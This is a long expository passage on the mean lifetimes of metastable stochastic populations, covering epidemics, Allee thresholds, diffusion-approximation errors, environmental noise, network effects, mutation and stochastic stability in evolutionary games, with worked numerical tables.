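
| Population N | Lifetime from the formula | Exact lifetime | Exact lifetime if recovery takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53 | 68 | 1.3 years |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁴ | 230 years |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2.5 million years |

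The formula's estimate is about 22% too low for 20 people and 4% for 100. Doering and colleagues show that its relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With equally infectious people in both groups, the disease would disappear from the group of 20 within a year or two but persist in the group of 100 for longer than the human species has existed.

The lifetime is just as sensitive to R. For 100 people, the formula gives about 2,000 recovery times at R = 1.5 and about 10¹⁸ at R = 3. Below R = 1 there is no barrier, and Doering and colleagues find that the mean lifetime of a large outbreak grows only as the logarithm of N. At R = 1 it grows as √N.

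These lifetimes assume that the disease is already established. An outbreak that starts with n cases may die out soon, so its mean lifetime is about 1 − R⁻ⁿ times that of an established one. With R = 2 and a single case, the mean is halved. Few outbreaks last close to this average, since about half end within a few recovery times and the rest last about as long as an established outbreak. With ten initial cases and the same R, fewer than one outbreak in a thousand dies out early.

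#### The same rate equation with different lifetimes

Knowing the rate equation is not enough to calculate a lifetime. Assaf and Meerson work through several models of route A, three of which turn out to share the equation

dx/dt = (R − 1)x − Rx².

The formulas for mean lifetime give very different results for three population models at R = 2 and N = 100, even though all three populations settle at 50 individuals and approach that level at the same speed. In the epidemic model, crowding prevents new infections. In the Verhulst model, crowding causes extra deaths. In the third model, particles branch in two, decay singly and annihilate in pairs.

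| Effect of crowding | Barrier | Mean lifetime for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer births (epidemic) | 0.193 | 120 million |
| More single deaths (Verhulst) | 0.153 | 1.6 million |
| Deaths in pairs (annihilation) | 0.137 | 510,000 |

The rate equation contains only the difference between gains and losses, but the noise depends on the number and size of the events. In the Verhulst population, crowding adds deaths that extra births must balance, so more events occur per unit of time and the fluctuations are larger. Pairwise annihilation makes them larger still because it removes two particles at once. Someone who fitted the rate equation perfectly to data on average growth could therefore still be wrong about the lifetime by a factor of more than 200.

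The population with B = 1.5 and N = 300, which settles at 100 according to its rate equation, has a barrier of (B − 1 − ln B)/B, or 0.063. The Verhulst formula also gives its mean lifetime, which is about 115 million times the average life of an uncrowded individual.

### Route B: falling below a threshold

Ecologists call it a strong Allee effect when a population shrinks below some critical density, for instance because individuals fail to find mates.

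Hou, Yan and Zhou (2026), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth–death processes*, prove a formula for the lifetime of such a population. Let x₁ be the threshold and x₂ the stable size, both as fractions of N. Let β be the total birth rate at the stable size, divided by N. The mean lifetime of a settled population is then approximately

2π/(β√(|Φ″(x₁)|Φ″(x₂))) · exp(N(Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₂))).

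This is Kramers' formula with Φ for the potential, 1/N for the noise strength and one new factor, β, which measures turnover. If births and deaths are twice as frequent at every population size, the population goes through the same sequence of sizes in half the time, so its lifetime is half as long.

Assaf and Meerson had already derived the same expression in 2009 with the WKB method, a technique from quantum mechanics, by looking for a probability distribution of the form exp(−N × some function). They tested one example numerically at N = 200 and found very good agreement, except where the barrier was low. Hou and colleagues prove the expression and show that its error shrinks at least as fast as (ln N)³/√N. They also prove that the population has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, which for large N is close to a bell curve around the stable size.

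Their example is a population in which each individual's birth rate rises linearly with density and its death rate rises with the square of density. With one choice of constants, the birth rate at density x is 0.2 + 1.2x and the death rate is 0.4 + x². The rates are equal at x = 0.2 and x = 1, so for N = 100 the threshold is 20 individuals and the stable size is 100. The barrier is 0.107, and β is 1.4. The formula gives a mean lifetime of about 190,000 time units. During that time, the population typically fluctuates by about 13 individuals above or below the stable size. For N = 200, the mean lifetime is about eight billion time units.

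#### Early extinction or long survival

In route A, nearly every population that grows beyond a handful of individuals reaches the same settled state. In route B, the starting size determines whether the population settles or dies out early. Hou and colleagues show that, at times much longer than N² and much shorter than the mean lifetime, the population has almost always either reached the stable size and follows the quasi-stationary distribution, with probability α, or gone extinct, with probability 1 − α. Such times exist because the lifetime grows exponentially.

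The requirement of N² is cautious. According to a spectral gap theorem that Hou and colleagues cite, the relaxation rate of a large population approaches the smallest of three rates: the rate at which a tiny population dies away, the rate at which a population moves off the threshold, and the rate at which it returns to the stable size. In the example these are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.8. Moving off the threshold is therefore the slowest process, and the relaxation time is about six time units, compared with a lifetime of 190,000 for N = 100.

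α is the probability that the population reaches the stable size before it reaches zero. On the landscape Φ, it equals the share of the area under the curve e^(NΦ), between zero and the stable size, that lies to the left of the starting size. For large N, nearly all of this area is in a narrow bell centred on the threshold. A population that starts exactly at the threshold has half of the bell on each side, so it is equally likely to go extinct early or survive for a long time.

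A settled population that falls to its threshold recovers in about half of cases, so it first reaches the threshold after about half of its mean lifetime. For the same reason, Kramers' particle leaves its well in half the time it needs to reach the next one.

Away from the threshold, the odds change over a distance of about √N individuals. Hou and colleagues prove that, for a population starting z√N individuals above the threshold, α approaches

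𝒩(√|Φ″(x₁)| · z),

where 𝒩 is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example with N = 10,000, the threshold is 2,000 individuals and √N is 100.

| Starting size | Chance of long survival |
|---|---|
| 1,900 | 9% |
| 1,950 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 2,050 | 75% |
| 2,100 | 91% |

Adding 50 individuals to a population at the threshold, an increase of 2.5%, raises its chance of long survival from 50% to 75%. Adding 50 to a population of 1,500 or 3,000 would make almost no difference. As N grows, the zone of uncertainty becomes wider in absolute numbers but narrower as a share of the population. For N = 1,000,000, the chance of long survival rises from 25% to 75% between 199,500 and 200,500 individuals, so the threshold is nearly as sharp as in the rate equation.

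A small population at the threshold has only approximately even odds of reaching the stable size. With N = 100, the chance is 44%, calculated by adding up the exact ratios of death to birth rates. It is below half because the landscape falls more steeply towards zero than towards the stable size, and in a small population the zone of uncertainty is wide enough for this asymmetry to affect the odds.

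#### When conditions worsen

Both kinds of barrier vanish if conditions deteriorate far enough, but at different rates. In the epidemic, the barrier is about δ²/2 when R exceeds 1 by a small amount δ. For route B, Assaf and Meerson analyse particles that need a partner to reproduce, with a threshold at (1 − δ)N and a stable size at (1 + δ)N. When δ is small, the barrier is about 2δ³/3.

Cubing δ makes the barrier much lower when δ is small. At δ = 0.1, the barrier is 0.005 for the epidemic and 0.00067 for the particles, so the exponent reaches 10 at N = 2,000 for the epidemic but only at N = 15,000 for the particles. A population on route B can therefore have a stable size well above zero and a threshold clearly below it, and still have almost no protection against random fluctuations.

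### When there is no potential

The construction of Φ relied on detailed balance, the condition that in equilibrium every move is as frequent as its reverse. A population that changes by one individual at a time satisfies this automatically, because after rising from n to n + 1 it can only return to n by reversing that step. Detailed balance can fail if several individuals die at once, as in pairwise annihilation, or if two species interact, and Φ then cannot be built from ratios. Predator and prey numbers, for example, tend to cycle in one direction more often than the other.

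Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell found a replacement, the quasipotential. Instead of giving each state a height, their theory first gives each path a cost. Suppose that without noise the system would move with velocity b(x), and that noise of strength D acts on it equally in all directions. The cost of a path is

¼ ∫ |dx/dt − b(x)|² dt.

Each path has an action, which is zero if the path follows b and positive otherwise. The probability that the system stays close to a path is roughly exp(−action/D). The quasipotential of a state is the lowest action of any path to it from the stable state, however long the path takes. The barrier is the smallest value of the quasipotential on the boundary of the stable state's basin of attraction.

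If the system has a potential V, this procedure recovers it. The deterministic velocity is then −V′(x), and the least-action path uphill retraces the downhill path in reverse, with velocity +V′(x). The two velocities differ by 2V′, so the action is ∫(V′)² dt. Since V′ dt = dx along this path, the action equals ∫V′ dx, which is ΔV.

Without detailed balance, the most likely path out of a stable state is not the reverse of the path back to it. Bouchet and Reygner split the system's velocity into a part that points straight down the quasipotential and a part that runs along its contours. When the system escapes, the downhill part reverses but the motion along the contours keeps its direction.

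The exponent of the escape time has the same form as before, with the quasipotential in place of the potential. The prefactor is harder to calculate. In the Eyring–Kramers formula it depends only on the landscape at the bottom and at the pass, but Bouchet and Reygner derive an additional factor that depends on the whole escape path. Their derivation assumes that the quasipotential is smooth near that path, which they expect in typical cases. The additional factor equals 1 if the equilibrium density is exactly proportional to exp(−quasipotential/D). According to Lee and colleagues, most rigorous proofs cover only that case, and very little is known beyond it.

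Populations need a different measure of how unlikely a path is, because their noise comes from discrete births and deaths. Replacing it with smooth noise can make the estimated lifetime wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with N. The principle is the same, and for a single species it leads to explicit formulas even without detailed balance. Assaf and Meerson obtained the barrier for pairwise annihilation this way. For several interacting populations, they note that even the exponent generally has no explicit formula. Researchers then compute the most likely path to extinction numerically and calculate the exponent from it. The path also shows which sequence of losses most often precedes an extinction.

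## What makes estimates of a lifetime wrong

When a lifetime grows as exp(N × barrier), a small error in the barrier becomes a large error in the lifetime. An error of 0.01 changes the lifetime by a factor of 2.7 if N is 100, and by a factor of 22,000 if N is 1,000. The barrier depends on measured rates, so errors in those measurements also affect the lifetime. For the epidemic among 100 people with a reproduction number R of 2, a 5% error in R changes the calculated lifetime by a factor of about ten.

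An estimated lifetime can be wrong even if the rates are measured perfectly. The method of calculation can distort the barrier, and the model can leave out something that affects the lifetime more than the barrier does.

### Treating births and deaths as smooth noise

Ecologists most often use the diffusion approximation for models too complicated for an exact formula, according to *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010). The approximation replaces separate births and deaths with continuous motion. The population drifts at a speed equal to the birth rate minus the death rate, with added Gaussian noise whose variance per unit of time is the sum of the two rates. The resulting equation for the probabilities, the Fokker–Planck equation, is much easier to solve than the original model.

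Doering and colleagues solved the epidemic model both ways. The table compares the two barriers and gives the factor by which the approximation underestimates the lifetime, with the prefactors included.

| R | Exact barrier | Diffusion barrier | Lifetime too short, N = 100 | Lifetime too short, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0721 | 0.0716 | 1.03 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.189 | 1.4 times | 56 times |
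| 3 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 8.5 times | 7 billion times |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.721 | 5,100 times | 10³⁸ times |

The continuous approximation gets worse as the population N grows, because N multiplies the error in the barrier. Doering and colleagues conclude that the approximation works only close to the threshold R = 1, where the number of infected people settles at a small share of N.

The diffusion approximation gets the lifetime wrong because it underestimates how unlikely each step against the drift is. Let ρ be the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate at some population size. In the exact calculation, losing one individual at that size adds ln ρ to the exponent of the lifetime. In the diffusion approximation, it adds 2(ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). These are almost equal at ρ = 1.1 (0.0953 and 0.0952), but differ clearly at ρ = 5 (1.61 and 1.33). The difference keeps growing with ρ because ln ρ has no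 upper limit and the approximate term never exceeds 2.

The diffusion approximation is accurate for typical fluctuations but can be far off for rare ones. Typical fluctuations are sums of many independent births and deaths, so by the central limit theorem they are close to Gaussian and depend only on their mean and variance, which the approximation gets right. The probability of an extreme run of deaths, however, depends on the full distribution of events. If births stay five times as frequent as deaths, the chance that the population ever falls ten below its starting size is 5⁻¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The approximation gives 1.6 in a million, which is about 16 times too high.

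Ovaskainen and Meerson say the method extrapolates from typical fluctuations to large ones. They see the same assumption in field research that uses the size of observed fluctuations as a proxy for extinction risk.

Tests of the Fokker-Planck approximation can miss its errors if they cover only conditions where it is accurate. *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction* (Yu and Li, 2018) shows that it agrees with the more accurate WKB method near the stable population size but diverges from it further away. A comparison with everyday fluctuations would therefore miss the error. Tests on extinction times can also mislead. Doering and colleagues cite earlier numerical work on a logistic model that seemed to confirm the approximation but covered only cases near the threshold.

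The diffusion approximation can also overestimate a lifetime. In *Spectral theory of metastability and extinction in a branching-annihilation reaction*, Assaf and Meerson studied particles that split in two and annihilate in pairs. The approximation does so in this model because it underestimates the probability of very low particle numbers. The true barrier is 2(1 − ln 2), or 0.614, but the approximation gives 0.648. With 100 particles in the settled state, the approximate lifetime is about 30 times too long.

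A better choice of drift and noise cannot fully correct the approximation. Doering and colleagues adjusted both to reproduce the exact barrier and the quasi-stationary distribution, but the prefactor was still wrong. Yu and Li identify one kind of system where the approximation is sound, in which nothing pulls the population back to a particular state, as in the voter model. Ordinary fluctuations are then enough to cause extinction, so no extrapolation is needed.

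### Bad luck that everyone shares

The barrier formulas assume that individuals are born and die independently, but a drought or a cold winter affects them all at once. *Phase diagram for logistic systems under bounded stochasticity* (Yahalom and Shnerb, 2018) compares demographic noise, which causes fluctuations of about √n in a population of size n, with environmental noise, which causes fluctuations proportional to n. For 10,000 animals, independent births and deaths typically change the total by about 100, whereas a winter that kills one in ten removes 1,000.

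Shared shocks also change how the lifetime depends on N. For example, a population might double in a good year, up to a ceiling of N, and lose a third of its members in a bad one, with good and bad years equally likely and independent. A population of 1,000 would fall below one individual after 18 bad years in a row, and a population of a million after 35. Because each bad year removes a fixed proportion, the number of bad years needed grows only as the logarithm of N. The probability of such a run therefore falls as a power of N, whereas the probability of N separate deaths in a row falls exponentially.

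Sequences with a few good years mixed in can also end in extinction, and there are many more of them. Yahalom and Shnerb's method takes them into account. The lifetime grows as N^q, and in this example q must satisfy

½ · 2^(−q) + ½ · (2/3)^(−q) = 1.

The solution is q = 1, so doubling the ceiling only doubles the lifetime. With demographic noise alone, it would square the exponential factor.

Their own model has an environment with two states, in which a small population grows at rate r + σ or r − σ. Each state lasts τ generations on average. They find three regimes:

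- If r is negative, the lifetime grows only as the logarithm of the initial population.
- If r is positive but smaller than σ, the population grows on average and shrinks in bad periods, and the lifetime follows a power law. When r is much smaller than σ, the exponent is 2r/(σ²τ).
- If r is larger than σ, the population grows even in the bad state, and the lifetime is again exponential in N.

In one numerical case, r is 0.003, σ is 0.08 and τ is 1.5. The exponent is then about 0.6, so a population ten times as large lasts only about four times as long.

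The exponential regime exists in this model only because the shocks are bounded. With Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, some periods are always bad enough to make the population shrink. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that sufficiently weak Gaussian noise lowers the barrier but leaves the lifetime exponential. However, the noise must be weak compared with 1/N, so at a fixed noise strength this result doesn't apply to large enough populations. They also caution that the classic derivations of the power law used the diffusion approximation, so the power law is well established only for populations near the extinction threshold.

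The duration of bad conditions also matters. If they last much longer than the population needs to recover, and the noise is strong, Ovaskainen and Meerson give a lifetime of roughly exp(r²/2v), where v is the variance of the growth rate. This expression does not depend on population size. If r is three standard deviations, the factor is e^4.5, or about 90, whether there are a thousand individuals or a million. In effect, the population survives until conditions become so bad that its growth rate falls to about zero, and having more individuals does not postpone that. Assaf and Meerson add that a population with a strong Allee effect has no power-law regime. As the noise gets stronger, its lifetime goes from exponential in N to almost independent of N.

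A single catastrophe can have a similar effect. Assaf and Meerson consider a Verhulst population in which all reproduction stops for a time T and then resumes. Near the threshold, the catastrophe adds roughly exp(−2S/(1 + e^T)) to the chance of extinction, where S is the exponent of the undisturbed lifetime and T is measured in average individual lifetimes. With S = 20, the undisturbed lifetime contains a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Stopping reproduction for one individual lifetime then adds a risk of about 2 in 100,000, and stopping it for two adds a risk of nearly 1%.

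Judging by headcount alone overstates how much size protects a population. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) explains that demographic noise matters only once few individuals are left, while environmental noise affects the population throughout its decline, however large it was at the start. A population is better protected when its parts do not share the same shocks. Yahalom and Shnerb note that if weather varies over distances shorter than the population's range, migration averages out the shocks and the lifetime increases.

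Some surveys recorded the initial size of bird and plant populations and checked later which had survived. Their results seem to fit a power law, although a single count is a poor measure of how many individuals a habitat can support.

Shared shocks can weaken the exponential law of survival too. When r is small, Yahalom and Shnerb find that the spectral gap closes and the final decline takes up a substantial part of the population's lifetime. Such a decline may be visible in a long record, and its causes, such as grazing or habitat loss, may be identifiable. When r is closer to σ, extinction is again a short, rare event with little warning.

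### Who interacts with whom

Most of the models so far are well mixed, meaning any individual can interact with any other. Restricting which individuals can interact can change the lifetime from exponential to polynomial in N, or the reverse.

In a coexistence game, each of two types does better when it meets the other type, so whichever type is rare has the advantage in a well-mixed population. This keeps the population near a stable mixture, and *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives a fixation time that grows exponentially with the population size N.

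Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2018), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, placed the same kind of game on a ring, where each individual meets only its two neighbours. The descendants of a single initial mutant form an unbroken block, so the number of each type can change only at the block's two ends. An individual at an end has one neighbour of each type whether the block covers a tenth of the ring or nine tenths. Being of the rarer type in the population as a whole therefore gives it no advantage, so the force that maintained the mixture is absent.

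In one version, a random individual dies and its two neighbours compete for the empty place. Under very strong selection, the fitter neighbour always wins. For some payoffs, a resident who dies at the edge of the mutant block is then replaced by a mutant, and a mutant who dies there is replaced by a resident. Both deaths are equally likely, so the length of the block follows an unbiased random walk. A successful mutant then needs about N³/4 replacements on average to take over. For N = 100 this is about 247,000, not far from the 167,000 for two equally fit types. For other payoffs the mutant wins both contests, and the time grows only as N².

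The order of events also matters. If the fittest individual first reproduces and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, Altrock and colleagues find that takeover can need only 2N − 3 steps, or 197 for N = 100. These results hold only for certain payoffs. With others, the population gets trapped switching between one and two mutants, and in the limit of infinitely strong selection neither type ever takes over.

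Population structure can also slow a takeover that would otherwise be quick. *Fixation times on directged graphs* (2023) describes a network with one-way links on which a mutant with a 10% fitness advantage takes time exponential in N to take over, while a mutant 100 times as fit as the residents takes only polynomial time.

#### Epidemics on networks

For epidemics, it is especially important how much the number of contacts varies from person to person. Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues (2012), in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs*, studied a disease from which people recover at rate 1 and which passes along each link at rate λ. On a large grid, the lifetime grows logarithmically with size if λ is below a critical value and exponentially if it is above. On random networks where the number of contacts follows a power law, so that a few people have very many,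 they proved that the lifetime grows exponentially with the number of people for any λ above zero. An infection near a well-connected person lasts long enough to reach another well-connected person, even if it spreads poorly elsewhere. The proof gives no value for the barrier, which could be tiny when λ is small.

How long an infection lasts depends on how rare people with very many contacts are. If they are rare enough, a sufficiently weak infection dies out quickly however large the network is, as *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (2025) reports in its summary of recent theorems.

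Korngut and Assaf (2025), in *Impact of network assortativity on disease lifetime in the SIS model*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that unequal numbers of contacts shorten an epidemic. The difference arises because they hold R constant rather than λ. At a fixed λ, inequality raises R because it makes it easier for a disease to spread. When they lowered λ to keep R the same, inequality reduced the barrier.

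Small differences in how many contacts people have can make an epidemic's lifetime much shorter. With 5,000 people and R = 1.3, the barrier is 0.0316 if everyone has the same number of contacts. If the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, Korngut and Assaf's formula lowers the barrier by only 0.0008, but the lifetime becomes about 50 times shorter. If 30% of links are also reserved for people with equal numbers of contacts, the lifetime is about 1,100 times shorter than when everyone has the same number. Korngut and Assaf explain that well-connected people then cluster together, and once that cluster recovers, the disease spreads much less easily. Linking well-connected people to poorly connected ones prolongs the epidemic.

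### Comparing lifetimes without knowing them

Inaccurate estimates of lifetimes often still rank them correctly. The diffusion approximation is wrong by a factor of thousands at R = 5 and N = 100, yet it ranks the four epidemics in the table correctly, because the approximate and exact barriers both rise with R. It is less reliable for comparing different models, since it underestimates the lifetime of the epidemic and overestimates that of the annihilating particles. Ranking populations by size is safe only if they face similar shocks, because a small population in a steady environment can outlast a much larger one in a variable environment.

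The direction of a change is usually easier to predict than its size. Raising R lengthens an epidemic, and adding environmental noise usually makes extinction more likely. Korngut and Assaf also found that, on many kinds of networks with low R, the barrier depended almost entirely on the share of people infected in the settled state. That share is a practical basis for comparison because it is much easier to calculate than a lifetime.

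Conservation biologists disagree about how much to rely on such models. Ovaskainen and Meerson cite researchers who question the usefulness of extinction forecasts because so many inputs are uncertain. Others defend the forecasts as a more objective way to classify threatened species than many alternatives. For that purpose, the models only have to rank species by risk in roughly the right order.

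A mean lifetime in years accounts only for the causes of extinction included in the model. The well-mixed epidemic among 100 people had a mean lifetime of 2.5 million years, so chance recoveries alone are very unlikely to end it within a human lifetime. This is not a forecast that the disease will still be there in a million years, because the model leaves out vaccination, changes in behaviour and everything else that might end the epidemic sooner.

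## How mutation, immigration or exploration removes an absorbing state

Immigration can restart an extinct population, and mutation can bring back a type that has died out. Exploration can bring back a behaviour that everyone has dropped, when someone tries an option nobody currently uses. The re-entry rate is the rate at which these processes restore what was lost. If it is above zero, the state is no longer absorbing.

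Only some kinds of random noise let a lost strategy return. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) describes several kinds of error in populations whose members imitate one another. If members spontaneously switch strategy with probability μ, a population without cooperators gains its first one at rate μ per step. Members may also misjudge how well others are doing, which affects who copies whom. In a uniform population, everyone has the same strategy, so copying the wrong person changes nothing and the state remains absorbing.

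Removing every absorbing state also requires a way to reintroduce each type that can be lost. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Fixation of a Deleterious Allele under Mutation Pressure and Finite Selection Intensity*, study a harmful gene variant that arises from the normal gene by mutation but never mutates back. Because mutation can always reintroduce the variant but can never restore the normal gene, the variant is certain to take over eventually, even though selection works against it. Their examples of such mutations include the loss of eyes in cave animals.

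A back-mutation rate of zero may be an approximation. Ashcroft, Michor and Galla (2014), in *Stochastic tunneling and metastable states during the somatic evolution of cancer*, model cells that acquire two mutations in sequence. They leave out reversals because the chance of mutating a particular DNA base in a cell division is only about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹. They also leave out any changes after the second mutation. These two omissions make a population of double mutants absorbing in the model, but real cells would go on changing.

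### One game with and without mutation

Two games from *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) show how re-entry affects a whole process. Each has two strategies, A and B, and a population of 100. In the coordination game, a player earns 2 against someone with the same strategy and 1 against someone with the other. The coexistence game swaps these payoffs, so the rarer strategy earns more. At each step, one player may adopt another's strategy. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence the switch, and at β = 0 they have no influence.

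Without mutation, both games end with everyone playing A or everyone playing B. In the coordination game, selection favours whichever strategy is already common, so stronger selection speeds up the takeover. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives a takeover time proportional to N ln N, compared with N² when the strategies are equally good. In the coexistence game, selection maintains an even mix, so a takeover requires a rare random fluctuation. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, derive a formula for the mean takeover time. For these 100 players, it gives about 7 million steps at β = 0.2 and about 2 × 10¹³ at β = 0.5. With no selection, an even mix lasts about 14,000 steps on average.

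Black and colleagues then add mutation at a rate of 1/101, so neither uniform state is absorbing any more and there is no fixation time to measure. They instead measure the mixing time, the time until the probabilities of the different population compositions are close to their long-run values. They find that stronger selection affects mixing times and fixation times in opposite ways.

| Game | Fixation time without mutation | Mixing time with mutation |
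|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Shorter under stronger selection | Longer under stronger selection |
| Coexistence | Longer under stronger selection | Shorter under stronger selection |

In the coexistence game, selection pushes the population away from all-A and all-B and towards an even mix, with or without mutation. Without mutation, the process still ends at all-A or all-B, whereas with mutation its long-run distribution has a single peak around the even mix.

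In the coordination game without mutation, selection carries the population to all-A or all-B, where the process stops. With mutation, the long-run distribution has two equal peaks, one near each end. A population that starts near all-A quickly settles into the nearer peak, but its distribution has not yet converged, because in the long run the population spends half its time near all-B. To reach all-B, it must cross the middle against selection. This crossing is an escape over a barrier, and Black and colleagues found that the mixing time grows exponentially with N. From an even split, chance sends the population to either end with equal probability, so the mixing time is short.

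### Waiting for a mutant that takes over

When mutations are rare, the population stays uniform for long periods. Let u be the probability that a newborn individual is a mutant and φ the probability that a single mutant's descendants take over the population. Each birth then starts a successful takeover with probability uφ, so the mean wait is

1/(u·φ) births.

To find φ, one compares the fitness of residents and mutants at every stage of the takeover. Let q₁ be the ratio of resident to mutant fitness when there is one mutant, q₂ that ratio multiplied by the ratio for two mutants, and so on. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* gives

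φ = 1/(1 + q₁ + q₂ + … + q_(N−1)).

For a neutral mutant, every term in the sum is 1, so φ is 1/N. For a mutant with relative fitness 0.9, the terms grow as (1/0.9)ᵏ, so the last few dominate the sum. The table uses N = 100 and u = 10⁻⁶.

| Mutant | Chance of taking over, φ | Mean wait in births |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fitness 1.1 | 9% | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| Neutral | 1% | 10⁸ |
| Relative fitness 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
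| Coordination game above, with reproduction proportional to payoff | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

For a neutral mutant, 10⁸ births in a population of 100 amount to a million generations, which is 1/u. Population size cancels out of this figure because a larger population produces more mutants, but each is less likely to take over. It doesn't cancel for a disadvantaged mutant. At a relative fitness of 0.9, doubling N to 200 raises the wait from 3.4 × 10¹¹ to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ births. The uniform population is then metastable, with a barrier of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105.

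The mutation probability u affects the wait much less than the mutant's fitness does. A tenfold increase in u shortens the wait tenfold, but raising the mutant's relative fitness from 0.9 to 1 shortens it by a factor of about 3,400. Helping a rare alternative spread may therefore move a population out of a bad uniform state sooner than introducing it more often.

The formula assumes that each mutant's descendants either die out or take over before the next mutant appears. This holds at u = 10⁻⁶, because a successful neutral takeover lasts about 9,900 births on average and a mutant arises about once in a million births. It fails if u is about 1/100, because the population is then rarely uniform. When leaving the state requires two mutations, the second can arise among the descendants of the first before they have taken over. The population then goes from no mutations to two without ever consisting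 only of single mutants, which Ashcroft and colleagues call stochastic tunnelling.

### Mistakes that have to coincide

In economics, the best-known models of re-entry assume that people normally choose the best response to what others are doing but make a mistake with a small probability ε. Kandori, Mailath and Rob introduced one such model in 1993, and Young introduced another that year. A single mistake usually has no lasting effect, because the person who made it returns to the best response. The population leaves an equilibrium only when enough people make mistakes at the same time to change the best response. If that takes k mistakes, the probability of leaving in each round is proportional to εᵏ, and the mean wait grows as ε⁻ᵏ.

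Suppose ten hunters each choose between stags and hares. A stag hunter gets 4 if their partner also hunts stags and nothing otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Stags are therefore the better choice only if more than three quarters of the population hunt them. If everyone hunts stags, three mistakes are enough to make hares the better choice, whereas it takes eight mistakes to make stags better if everyone hunts hares.

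| | All hunt stags | All hunt hares |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous mistakes needed to leave | 3 | 8 |
| Mean wait at ε = 0.01 | 8,800 rounds | 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds |
| Mean wait at ε = 0.001 | 8.4 million rounds | 2 × 10²² rounds |

Both waits grow without bound as ε shrinks, but the wait to leave hare hunting grows much faster. As ε approaches zero, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares, although everyone would earn more hunting stags. An outcome is called stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time in this limit. *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the concept to Foster and Young in 1990.

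The wait can be too long for the prediction to matter. With 100 hunters and ε = 0.01, stag hunting ends only if 26 of them make a mistake in the same round, which takes about 3 × 10²⁸ rounds on average. Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be far shorter if players respond only to their neighbours, because a small cluster of mistakes can then spread.

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) describes another way to shorten the wait. Its players are "muddlers" who abandon a strategy after a disappointing payoff and copy someone chosen at random. Because learning is noisy, a single mutation can be enough to reintroduce the missing strategy, which chance imitation may then spread until it becomes the better choice. The wait grows only as 1/ε, as in the formula 1/(u·φ), although φ can be exponentially small in a large population. The long-run outcome can also change, and in some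 of the games the population settles on the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

### Why the order of the limits changes the answer

Long-run predictions often combine three limits: time goes to infinity, the population becomes very large, and the mutation or mistake rate becomes very small. The result can depend on the order of the limits.

In the coexistence game at β = 0.2, for example, a mixed population of 100 without mutation lasts about 7 million steps before one strategy takes over, and one of 200 lasts about 2.4 × 10¹¹ steps. With a small mutation rate μ, a uniform population produces a mutant every 2/μ steps on average, and about one mutant in three restores the mixture. The uniform state therefore lasts about 6/μ steps, whatever the population size. Comparing the durations of the mixed and uniform states gives the long-run share of time with both strategies present.

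| Mutation rate μ | Share of time mixed, N = 100 | Share of time mixed, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about half | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 98% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 4% |

The population is almost always uniform if μ goes to zero while N stays fixed, and almost always mixed if N goes to infinity while μ stays fixed. Both results assume that time has already gone to infinity.

If we take μ to zero before taking time to infinity, the population stays forever in the first uniform state it reaches, so the outcome depends on its starting point and chance. If we take N to infinity before taking time to infinity, the rate equation applies.

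Binmore and Samuelson let time go to infinity first, then population size, and then let the mutation rate go to zero. They explain that reversing the last two limits can leave the system "stuck" after one strategy has accidentally gone extinct. For symmetric games with two strict equilibria, such as the stag hunt, they found that the order of these two limits sometimes makes no difference, but it can matter in other coordination models. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* cites a result that, at any fixed noise level, however low, only a small fraction of a large enough population plays the efficient strategy in the long run. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* notes that with many players, mistakes must be extremely rare for the stochastically stable outcome to appear.

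For a real population, comparing the time horizon of interest with the relevant waiting times is safer than relying on any of the limits. At μ = 10⁻⁹, a population of 100 is mixed only 0.1% of the time in the long run, but if it is mixed now, it has about an 87% chance of staying mixed for the next million steps.

### Two agents that stop cooperating

Exploration can make an exit possible without making it likely. *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (Vazquez, 2026) simulates two agents that repeatedly choose between a shared task and a private one. The shared task happens only if both choose it, and an agent that chooses it alone wastes the step and incurs a penalty. Each agent estimates how often the other chooses the shared task, using a running average with a memory of about 200 steps. As its estimate falls, the agent becomes less willing to choose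 the shared task. In the case Vazquez examines most closely, it stops choosing it altogether once the estimate is below 29%.

Each agent also explores by choosing the shared task with probability ε regardless of its estimate. At ε = 0, the state in which both have stopped is strictly absorbing, because neither agent sees the other try and so neither has a reason to try again.

At ε = 0.01, Vazquez ran 140 simulations with the same settings. In 93, the agents spent more than three quarters of the time in the cooperative state, and in 45 they spent less than a quarter. Only two runs fell in between. The first 10,000 steps gave almost no indication of which runs would collapse, so collapse seems to have been a rare event that could happen at any time. None of the 45 collapsed pairs recovered without intervention.

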